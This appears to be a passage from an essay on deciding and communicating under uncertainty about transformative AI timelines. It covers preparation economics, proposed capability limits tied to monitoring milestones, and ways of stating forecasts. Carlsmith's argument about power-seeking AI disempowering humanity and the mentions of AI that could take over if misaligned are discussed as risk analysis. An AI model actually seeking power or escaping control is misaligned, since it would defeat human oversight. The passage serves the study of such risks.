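It also matches different policies to different kinds of evidence.

| Policy | What should prompt action | What has to exist beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Security and safety | Dangerous abilities found in tests, before release | Access to unreleased models and staff who can test them |
| Support for research and industry | No particular event, since the support should be continuous | Steady funding |
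| Help for workers | Job losses, falling wages or changes in productivity | Money for unemployment insurance, places on training courses, and benefits that workers keep when they change jobs |

Safety policy can't wait for AI to spread through the economy, because a model that helps someone design a dangerous pathogen is a threat as soon as it exists. For these policies, Sarma and colleagues recommend assuming the earlier of the plausible dates. They argue that being caught unprepared would do much more harm than building test facilities too soon. This is again the argument that one mistake would be much worse than the other. They are right to use it here, because test facilities are cheap and restrict nobody, but their objections to it would apply again if they used it to support a ban.

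Help for workers can follow events more closely, but only if the government has built the system in advance, because passing laws and setting up training programmes takes years. According to the report, retraining might fail altogether if AI replaced a wide range of office jobs at once, because there might be no comparable new jobs to train for.

### When waiting is worth it, and when it isn't

Waiting has value when a decision-maker will learn something useful and can still act on it. The government in the earlier example can spend $10 billion on preparation, which cuts the loss from an early arrival from $100 billion to $30 billion. Suppose it gives early arrival a 20% chance. In billions of dollars, the expected losses are:

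Prepare now: 10 + 0.2 × 30 = 16

Never prepare: 0.2 × 100 = 20

Now suppose that in a year's time the government will know for certain whether AI is arriving early. If preparation would work just as well then, it can wait and pay only if it has to:

Wait: 0.2 × (10 + 30) = 8

Waiting halves the expected loss, because in four cases out of five the government never spends the $10 billion. But this assumes the government can prepare just as well a year later. If late preparation cut the loss only to $80 billion, waiting would have an expected cost of 0.2 × ($10 billion + $80 billion) = $18 billion, more than preparing now. Waiting is better only if late preparation can bring the loss below $70 billion.

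The example assumes that the evidence will be conclusive, which favors waiting. Sarma and colleagues, like Ord, think that experts may go on disagreeing until events settle the matter. Waiting is less useful the more slowly evidence arrives and the longer preparation takes.

Governments can often do better by starting only the slow part of the work. Suppose that $2 billion of the cost is for training inspectors, which takes years, and the other $8 billion is for equipment that the government can buy at short notice. If it trains the inspectors now and buys the equipment only when the evidence calls for it, the expected loss is:

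2 + 0.2 × (8 + 30) = 9.6

This is far below the $16 billion for preparing fully at once. The $2 billion buys the ability to prepare later, which economists call an option. If the government couldn't prepare effectively at the last minute without trained inspectors, it should be willing to pay up to $8.4 billion for them, the price at which the expected loss would also be $16 billion.

An irreversible step removes options, so it should require more evidence than a reversible one. A company that publishes the weights of an AI model, the numbers that determine how it behaves, can't get the copies back. Creating a superintelligence that people can't control would be the extreme case. A government that delays such a step can still allow it later, so it has a reason to delay if it expects to learn something in the meantime. But delay also has irreversible effects, such as the deaths of patients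 who needed a new medicine.

Restrictions can also be harder to lift or keep than expected. Ord prefers a moratorium on superintelligence to a pause. According to Wiblin's summary of the interview, a pause suggests that development will resume automatically, while a moratorium stays in force until society sees a compelling case for ending it. Ord acknowledges that a moratorium could fail, because companies might accumulate computing power and stay just below the permitted level, ready to race as soon as the ban ended. But he also thinks it could become easier to maintain over time, as investors stopped betting on superintelligence and people came to regard its absence as normal.

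### Triggers and limits on capability

Instead of choosing a date, governments could decide in advance what to do when AI reaches a certain level of ability. Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments should rethink any plan based on late arrival if AI systems can complete software projects lasting several weeks on their own, or if AI automates more than half of AI research. But they doubt that these thresholds should be "trip wires" that set off a response automatically. AI systems have already passed professional exams and mastered tests that the test designers expected to stay difficult for years, but no single milestone changed policy dramatically. Thresholds are hard to define in advance, people argue about whether AI has crossed them, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody can foresee.

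It is hard to tell when AI is doing half of AI research. If research consisted mainly of coding, AI would already have passed that threshold at Anthropic, where Claude writes most of the code. Ord thinks the harder part of research is deciding which ideas to try, and that even instantaneous programming might not change the timeline much. Two officials could therefore accept the same figures and disagree about whether the threshold had been reached. A trigger that only requires officials to review their plans is still useful, because a false alarm would take up only a few meetings. A trigger that automatically closed data centres would need a much clearer definition.

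In November 2026, OpenAI's leaders proposed rules of the stricter kind. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Jakub Pachocki suggested limits shared by all AI companies, with perplexity as the common measure. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that, a week later, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for agreed limits on how far AI may surpass people, with safeguards required before each step up.

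Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next fragment of a text after pretraining, its first stage of training. A perplexity of 2 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as someone choosing between two equally likely fragments. Companies usually report its logarithm, called the loss, and a lower loss means better prediction. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports OpenAI's figures for the loss, which was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, and about 0.76 when models began to solve open problems in mathematics. With natural logarithms, that is a fall in perplexity from about 2.7 to 2.1. Under Pachocki's proposal, companies wouldn't cross the first limit until their methods of monitoring AI behaviour reached a specific milestone.

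Such a rule doesn't depend on a forecast. It would apply the same way whether a model reached the limit in 2027 or 2040, and it would cost little until a company came close. It would therefore suit people who expect transformative AI soon as well as those who think it is decades away. Someone who is sure that AI will never reach the limit has no reason to object except the cost of checking.

Anthropic's reply of 4 December exposed problems with using perplexity as the yardstick. Jared Kaplan, one of the company's founders, published Anthropic's own loss figures and pointed out that each company tests its models on its own private code, so nobody can compare the results. Kaplan also argued that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards a model for results that score well, and that this could be more dangerous. The Rupture Brief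 cites two OpenAI models from Kaplan's figures, GPT-4o and o1, which both have a loss near 0.904 but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. The difference came from training after the stage that perplexity measures, so the two models would have counted as equally capable under a limit on perplexity.

This is a serious objection to perplexity as the only measure, but not to limits on capability in general. Companies could agree on several measures, including tests of finished models. Ord has suggested other limits, such as a ceiling on capability, a cap on its yearly growth, or a cap on the computing power companies use to automate AI research. A limit on yearly growth would give people time to see the effects of each generation of models before the next one arrives.

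Someone has to check whichever measure is used. The Altman and Brockman essay names no outside inspector, while Kaplan's post raises the possibility of placing independent evaluators inside the companies. Without them, each company would judge for itself whether it had reached the limit, and would have strong commercial reasons to decide that it had not. Altman and Brockman wrote that pausing the training of OpenAI's top models in September put the company at a real competitive disadvantage, and a company that stopped at an agreed limit would face a similar disadvantage if its rivals carried on.

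A limit on capability also shifts some of the uncertainty about dates to how long companies would have to wait, because nobody knows when models will reach the first limit or when monitoring will be good enough to let them pass it. If models reached the limit in 2027 and monitoring wasn't good enough until 2032, companies would have to wait five years. Such a rule makes research on monitoring more urgent, since every year it saves could shorten the wait. The rule will last only if companies and their governments would accept a wait that long.

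## How should the uncertainty be stated to others?

Before President Kennedy authorised the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, he asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff, his senior military advisers, to assess the plan. They privately put its chance of success at about 30%, but in their report they wrote only that it had "a fair chance". The general who wrote the report expected readers to take this as "not too good", while Kennedy thought it meant the odds were favourable. Both men later blamed the wording, according to *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2017).

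The Joint Chiefs had a number and left it out. People who report forecasts of transformative AI can make the same mistake. They also need to explain how little evidence supports the number without making the event sound unlikely.

### Seven forms for one forecast

The table shows Kokotajlo's March 2026 forecast in each of the usual forms. The forecast was about AI as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The table's wording is illustrative.

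| Form | The forecast in that form | What listeners learn | What they lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named year | "It will arrive in 2028" | The most likely single year | He gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then |
| Median | "As likely as not by 2030" | The halfway point | How far the dates spread on either side |
| Interval | "80% likely between 2027 and some time after 2050" | The spread | Which dates within it are most likely |
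| Full distribution | "28% by January 2029, 35% in the next four years, 13% in the four after that, 24% later or never" | Nearly everything | A figure that is easy to remember |
| Bound | "At least a 25% chance by January 2029" | A minimum to plan for | How much higher the chance might be, and everything about later dates |
| Verbal phrase | "Likely by the mid-2030s" | A rough impression | The probability, since people understand "likely" differently |
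| "We do not know" | "Nobody knows when it will arrive" | That they shouldn't trust a single date | Whether the chance in the next few years is 1% or 50% |

Forecasters often give a single year, and Ord objects to this in his essay for Forethought. Kokotajlo's median was about four years away, and Ord thinks almost everyone who heard "four years" would understand something like three to five. But Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance to the first year and another 10% to dates more than 25 years off. Ord imagines a smart official who understands the full distribution and concludes that Kokotajlo has no idea when it will happen, since it could be next year or six presidential terms away. Ord concedes that "no idea" understates the information in the forecast but considers it a much better summary than "four years".

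"No idea" may be a better summary of the date, but it is a poor basis for a decision. An official who remembered only that phrase might not prepare at all, even though Kokotajlo gave a 63% chance that such AI would exist by January 2033. Ord's division of the forecast by presidential term avoids both problems. It needs only four numbers, which cover periods that governments already use for planning.

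Academics who name a year may mean a median, but Ord observes that most people take it as the date after which they can complain that nothing has happened. By that standard, a perfectly calibrated forecaster who publishes medians will look wrong half the time, and one who names the most likely year may look wrong even more often. Ord fears that if a named year passes without transformative AI, people will dismiss the whole community that worries about AI, including those who never named that year.

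Single dates can also make people seem to disagree when they don't. If one person warns that AI could transform the world in a few years and another replies that 10 to 20 years is more likely, both are right on Ord's forecast.

The scenario *AI 2027* has a single year in its title, and many news outlets presented it as a sharp prediction, according to Ord, who expects some people to treat it as discredited when 2027 comes. Within weeks of the launch, Kokotajlo and colleagues reported that almost a million people had visited their website. The launch post, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, was less definite about the date, with the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that the group wrote it because they knew of no good scenario that tried to follow events all the way through.

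The way the forecasters presented their work caused some of the later confusion. Newspapers compared AI Futures Project's old most likely year with a new median, and the group admitted that it had not displayed its old medians or its new most likely year very prominently. Its new website also opened with a forecast that used Lifland's assumptions. Four newspapers implied that this was Kokotajlo's view, although a note on the page explained whose it was. The group has since made Kokotajlo's assumptions the default.

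A vivid scenario is hard to write without dates, but writers can still report the same measure each time they publish a forecast, such as the median with its 80% interval, so that readers can compare the forecasts directly.

### What people hear in "likely"

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, gives its probability words fixed meanings. For example, "very likely" means above 90% and "unlikely" means below 33%. *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (Budescu, Por and colleagues, 2014) tested how well the public understands these words. Almost 11,000 people, in 25 samples covering 24 countries and 17 languages, read eight sentences from the panel's reports. For each sentence, they estimated the probability that the authors meant, along with its lower and upper bounds.

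In every sample, people took the words to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended. When one sentence said heat waves were "very likely" to become more frequent, the vast majority of participants took this to mean around 70%, according to Fordham University.

The researchers gave one group the panel's table of definitions and showed the other group the numbers in the sentences themselves, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". Putting the numbers in the sentences brought people's estimates closer to the intended ones and led speakers of different languages to interpret the words more similarly. It also doubled the share of people who correctly understood the most extreme words.

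*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) also recommends changing the definitions to match ordinary usage. Budescu and other colleagues based new definitions on the answers of American participants. These matched about 40% of the estimates that British and Australian participants gave, compared with 26% for the IPCC's own definitions. Even the new definitions failed to match most of the estimates, which is a strong reason to print the number next to the word.

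Describing the probability of an AI outcome in words makes extreme estimates sound more moderate. If a panel called an AI catastrophe "very unlikely" and meant 2%, many readers would think the risk was much larger. If it called the arrival of transformative AI by 2100 "very likely", many would take that to mean about 70%.

Stating a probability in words instead of numbers may change people's decisions, even when they translate the words into the intended numbers. *Words or Numbers?* (2025) describes a laboratory experiment that found this effect for medium and high probabilities.

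Few experiments have used forecasts about AI. In a March 2024 survey of Americans, researchers told three randomly chosen groups that AI able to replace workers in many professions would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060, and gave a fourth group no date. They expected the nearer dates to increase support for measures such as retraining or a basic income. According to ScienceBlog, support barely changed, and people who read about 2060 worried more about losing their jobs within ten years than those who read about 2026. Anil Menon, one of the researchers, is quoted in UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* as calling people's beliefs about these risks "stubborn". The researchers suspect that many people didn't believe the earlier date.

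None of the groups received a range or a probability, so the survey can't show whether those would have worked better. AI has also advanced a great deal since March 2024, so people may find an early date easier to believe now. Still, the result is a reason not to leave out the later part of a forecast to make it sound more urgent.

### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

Experts sometimes hide their uncertainty because they fear the public will think them incompetent. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments that tested this fear. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about British unemployment, the number of tigers in India or the rise in global temperature. Everyone saw an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. One group also saw a range, from 1,413,000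 to 1,555,000. Another read that there was "some uncertainty" and that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

| What people read | Trust in the number, out of 7 | Trust in the report's writers, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate only | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Estimate and range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Estimate and a sentence admitting uncertainty | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The range made no statistically clear difference to trust, while the vague sentence reduced trust in the number by one point. A later experiment on migration, a more divisive subject, gave similar results, and people's opinions of immigration didn't change how they responded to the uncertainty. The researchers also ran a test with 1,531 readers on the live BBC News website. Some read that unemployment had risen to 3.9%, and others that it had risen to "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)". Readers who saw the range noticed the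 uncertainty but trusted the figure and the statisticians about as much as the other readers did. When the researchers combined the first four experiments, they found that a range slightly reduced trust in the number, but much less than a vague sentence did.

The follow-up *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* also found that admitting uncertainty without saying how much there was lowered trust in the information more than giving a range did. It advises communicators not to replace a range with a general statement that there is uncertainty. But ranges don't reassure everyone. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* cites research on environmental health risks in which 25% to 49% of participants took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8% to 20% took it as a sign of the opposite.

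All these statistics concerned the past or present, where a true figure exists and someone could in principle find it. People may respond differently to a forecast, especially one whose range covers a century. One experiment by van der Bles and colleagues did use a wide range, describing a fall in unemployment of 116,000 with a range from 17,000 to 215,000. Trust in the number held up when people saw both the estimate and the range, but fell when they saw the range alone. If this carries over to AI, "around 2038, but anywhere from 3 to 100 years away" should earn more trust than "anywhere from 3 to 100 years away", and much more than "the timing is uncertain".

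### How much accuracy rounding loses

Intelligence analysts often avoid numerical probabilities because they think precise ones would be arbitrary. Mark Lowenthal, who wrote a leading textbook on intelligence, asks what separates a 6-in-10 chance from a 7-in-10 chance "beyond greater conviction".

Friedman and colleagues tested this with 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people made about world politics between 2011 and 2015. They measured the forecasts' errors with the Brier score before and after rounding each forecast as if the forecaster had used words. A phrase like "we judge that" implies only that something is more likely than not, so they rounded every forecast above 50% to 75%, the midpoint between 50% and 100%. "Low", "moderate" and "high" confidence divide the scale into three parts, and the official list of words for American analysts divides it into seven. The table shows how much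 the error grew on the median question.

| Forecasters | Seven official terms | Three confidence levels | "We judge that" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained individuals | 0.6% | 3.6% | 9.9% |
| Trained groups | 0.9% | 11.0% | 30.1% |
| Superforecasters | 1.7% | 54.7% | 141.7% |
| Everyone | 0.9% | 7.3% | 22.1% |

Vague language therefore wastes the most information when the forecasters are good. The reason is partly arithmetical. If an event has a true probability p and the forecaster reports q, the expected Brier score is:

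p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

Rounding 95% to 75% raises the expected error from 0.0475 to 0.0875, an increase of 84%. Rounding 55% to 75% adds the same 0.04, but that is an increase of only 16% because the error was already 0.2475. Rounding therefore increases error proportionally most for confident forecasts, which superforecasters are often accurate enough to make.

These forecasters were answering questions that closed 76 days later on average, so the study can't show that anyone can distinguish a 60% chance of transformative AI by 2100 from a 65% chance. Even in the tournament, about three quarters of the forecasts were multiples of five percentage points. For arrival by 2100, where defensible estimates run from 40% to 90%, rounding to the nearest ten points adds very little to the expected error, at most 0.05², or 0.0025.

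Rounding an extinction estimate can remove all the useful information. The official American list of probability terms defines "remote" as 1% to 5%. That range includes the AI experts' median estimate of 3% in the 2022 tournament, but the list has no term for the superforecasters' 0.38%. "One in 30" and "one in 260" would preserve the difference.

### Numbers as an aid to argument, and as false precision

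Rounding studies assume that the original number contains some information, which critics of AI risk estimates doubt. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gives numbers because he thinks they communicate his best guesses, and help people disagree productively, better than a phrase such as "significant risk". This reason doesn't depend on the numbers being accurate.

Carlsmith divides the argument that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2070 into six premises. He gives a 65% chance to the first, that people will be able to build AI systems that plan, understand how power works and outperform the best humans at tasks such as research or persuasion. If people can build them, he gives an 80% chance that there will be strong incentives to do so. If both premises are true, he gives a 40% chance that systems that would seek power in unintended ways, but still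 look attractive enough to use, will be much easier to build than safe ones. These three probabilities multiply to about 21%, and the remaining three premises reduce that to about 5%.

A reader who disagrees can change one number and keep the rest. Someone who is 95% sure that people will be able to build such systems by 2070, but accepts Carlsmith's other figures, gets a total of about 7%. The list also separates whether powerful AI will arrive from what it would do.

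In May 2022, about a year after publishing the report, Carlsmith raised his total to more than 10%. If he had written "significant risk" both times, readers would not have known that his estimate had at least doubled. The change also shows how weakly the evidence supported the first figure. Carlsmith had called it highly unstable and asked readers to hold the numbers "very lightly". He also warned that his friends and colleagues were heavily selected for being worried about AI.

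Other people tend to drop such warnings when they repeat the number. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor describe how Lina Khan, while chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called her view techno-optimistic because she put the chance of an AI catastrophe at only 15%. Her remark bewildered experts, and Narayanan and Kapoor would call a view techno-optimistic only if it put the risk about a thousand times lower. They argue that experts turn vague fears into "pseudo-precise numbers", which policymakers then turn back into vague fears. They would rather people simply said they were worried, and they praise the Center for AI Safety's public statement on AI risk for its bluntness, though they disagree with it.

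Khan's 15% can also be used to argue for giving numbers. If she had only called herself an optimist, nobody would have learned that she still saw about a one-in-seven chance of disaster. Her figure needed a comparison, such as the risk people accept from aircraft or the break-even probability of a particular policy.

Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to forecasters publishing, as long as each forecast comes with a clear account of the process and evidence behind it. Carlsmith's list of premises at least partly provides this, so the two sides agree on more than it first appears.

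### Saying how firm the number is

In 2016, Karnofsky forecast at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within the next 20 years, which he held with "moderate robustness", and at least a 1% chance, which he held with "high robustness". Stating each minimum with its robustness helps people whose decision needs only a minimum. If a precaution is worth taking at any probability above 0.5%, the 1% minimum is enough to justify it. If the precaution is worth taking only above 5%, the case for it depends on the less robust 10% minimum. If the threshold is 14%, neither minimum shows whether the precaution is justified.

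Bounds tell listeners nothing about how high the probability might be, and "robustness" can mean different things. Suppose it means that Karnofsky was 70% sure that a thorough investigation would give at least 10%, and 95% sure that it would give at least 1%. These percentages are invented. The lowest present credence consistent with both is:

0.7 × 10% + 0.25 × 1% + 0.05 × 0% = 7.25%

Someone could therefore make both statements honestly while putting the chance of transformative AI slightly below 10%. Stating a best guess alongside the bounds would remove the ambiguity.

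Jeffrey Friedman and the economist Richard Zeckhauser divide confidence in an estimate into three parts: how reliable the evidence is, how widely reasonable opinions differ, and how much new information might change the estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor think that forecasts of extinction from AI rest on unreliable evidence and that reasonable opinions about the risk differ widely. The third part is the resilience that separated the seed merchant's 10% from the gardener's. A decision-maker can use it, but not the first two, to judge whether waiting for more research is worthwhile.

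The IPCC has a separate scale for confidence, with five levels from very low to very high, based on the quality of the evidence and how far experts agree. The scale is meant to keep the strength of the support for a claim separate from the claim's probability, but even professionals mix the two. In a 2017 report, American intelligence agencies judged that Russia had tried to help Donald Trump win the 2016 election. The CIA and FBI had "high confidence" in this judgement and the National Security Agency had "moderate confidence", but the report's key judgements used none of the official words for probability. Friedman and colleagues point out that many readers would take the higher confidence as a higher probability.

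The same confusion would be especially harmful with AI. "We have low confidence that transformative AI will arrive by 2040" sounds like a prediction that it won't, even if the speaker means that the evidence is poor. It would be clearer to say, "Our best guess is 50%, but the evidence is thin, and reasonable people say anything from 20% to 80%."

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), the most official recent statement on the subject, gives no probabilities. More than 100 experts contributed to it, and 29 countries, the United Nations, the OECD and the European Union each nominated a member of its advisory panel. It describes the overall course of general-purpose AI as "deeply uncertain", according to Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026). The law firm Wiggin quotes its view that by 2030 progress could plausibly "slow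 or plateau", "continue at current rates" or "accelerate dramatically". The report treats loss of control separately and notes that experts disagree widely about its likelihood, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

Many governments can accept this wording, and it gives officials a reason not to rule out rapid progress. But it also leaves them free to plan for whichever of the three outcomes they prefer, as Ord's mayor did with the volcano, and no event could show it to be wrong. By November METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed, but the statement would have been equally consistent with a slowdown. The experts could have given their individual probabilities for each outcome and published the spread, as in the 2022 tournament, without agreeing on a single figure.

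### Speaking to people who distrust the numbers

The AI researcher Richard Ngo thinks many arguments about AI risk go wrong because people follow different rules when they state a probability. He writes in *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms* (Ngo, 2023) that some people report whatever their own model of the world implies, while others first adjust for flaws in the model that they can't identify. Someone in the second group whose model contains no plausible future in which humans and aliens cooperate might still give cooperation a 10% or 30% chance.

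When someone of the first kind announces a 90% chance of catastrophe, a listener of the second kind hears a claim to predict the future better than anyone could. They then argue about whether such confidence is possible and never discuss the reasons for expecting a catastrophe. Ngo says this kept happening in his debate with Yudkowsky.

He advises speakers to describe their model instead of the world where they can, for example by saying "I see vanishingly few plausible paths by which we survive" instead of "we're all going to die". When they do make a claim about the world, they should use words such as "probably", which would still be accurate if the adjustment for unknown flaws were larger or smaller. If they give a number, they should explain how large an adjustment it includes.

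Ngo argues that the size of the adjustment often has little effect on what people should do. A listener might respond to the same argument with a credence of 10%, 50% or 90% and still discuss the reasons behind it. That works for a conversation, but a decision may depend on which of these is right. The government in the earlier example should prepare if the chance of an early arrival is above 14%, so it should prepare at 50% but not at 10%. Ngo's advice is a good way to begin a discussion with a minister, but the minister will eventually need a number.

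Ngo also considers it unprincipled to assign the probability of unforeseen possibilities to "yes" or "no" according to who bears the burden of proof. Someone might think it 50% likely that transformative AI will arrive this century and 20% likely that it won't, and leave 30% for possibilities they can't foresee, including that the question makes no sense. People often shorten this to "50% yes, 50% no", adding the 30% to "no" because they expect those who say "yes" to prove their case. If they placed the burden of proof on the sceptics instead, the same beliefs would become "80% yes". Reporting all three numbers avoids this problem.

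The first readers to reply raised several objections. One reader argued that doubting a model doesn't necessarily make people more optimistic, because the effect depends on what they would believe without the model, just as it does in the earlier correction for flawed arguments.

Another reader suggested naming the conditions under which the forecast would fail. For example, a speaker could say they are 90% sure of a catastrophe if a company builds a certain kind of AI, provided that the company keeps behaving as it does now and the AI is cheap to run. This seems the most useful of the replies, because it gives a sceptic specific assumptions to question. But as a further reply objected, it can't cover everything, because some of the concepts in the forecast may turn out to be misguided.

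Other readers doubted that better wording would help much. One thought Cowen and Yudkowsky disagreed about how to reason about new technologies, and would have kept disagreeing even if Yudkowsky had said "at least 10%" instead of "more than 90%". Ngo agreed that the philosophical differences run deep, but thought they might matter little once people discuss AI in detail. Another reader thought sceptics who say that AI can't be forecast should explain why, and should avoid confident forecasts about other things that are equally hard to predict.

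### One forecast for three readers

People could easily reduce Ord's March 2026 forecast to "AI will transform the world in 2038". A minister, a journalist and a researcher each need a better summary than that, covering different parts of the forecast.

Suppose the minister has to decide on the $10 billion of preparations in the earlier example, which are worth their cost if the chance of arrival before 2035 is above one in seven. The minister needs probabilities for the years in which the government can act, and a comparison with that threshold:

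Toby Ord puts the chance that AI will transform the world at about one in ten by early 2029, one in five by early 2031 and one in two by 2038. He gives a one in ten chance that it will take more than a century or never happen. These are judgements, and other experts give dates many years earlier or later. By Ord's estimates, the chance that this happens before 2035 is above one in seven, the level at which our preparations are worth making. His figures don't measure how likely AI is to cause a disaster.

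A journalist has less space and will probably lead with a year. The text should therefore explain what the year means and give a range that is hard to separate from it:

> Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, thinks there is an even chance that AI will transform the world by 2038. His range runs from three years to a hundred, and he sees a one in five chance that the true answer falls outside it. If nothing has happened by 2038, that won't prove him wrong. His forecast doesn't cover whether such AI will do harm.

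The researcher may want to compare the forecast with others or score it later. To do either, they need the definition of transformative AI, the date and as much of the probability distribution as possible.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event | AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned, and is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress |
| Date of forecast | March 2026; median repeated in July |
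| 10th percentile | 2029 |
| 20th percentile | About 2031 |
| Median | 2038 |
| 90th percentile | About 2126; the remaining 10% includes "never" |
| Basis | Personal judgement, giving weight to disagreement among experts |
| Range of expert opinion | Medians for similar events run from 2029 (Kokotajlo, April 2026) to 2047 (AI researchers, 2023) |
| Effect of new evidence | Ord expects the uncertainty to last until the events are close |
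| Not included | The probability of catastrophe after arrival |

The AI Futures Project assumes in its recent forecast that governments won't slow AI down. A careful researcher would also check whether Ord's dates allow for a slowdown, since different expectations about politics may explain part of the gap between the two forecasts.
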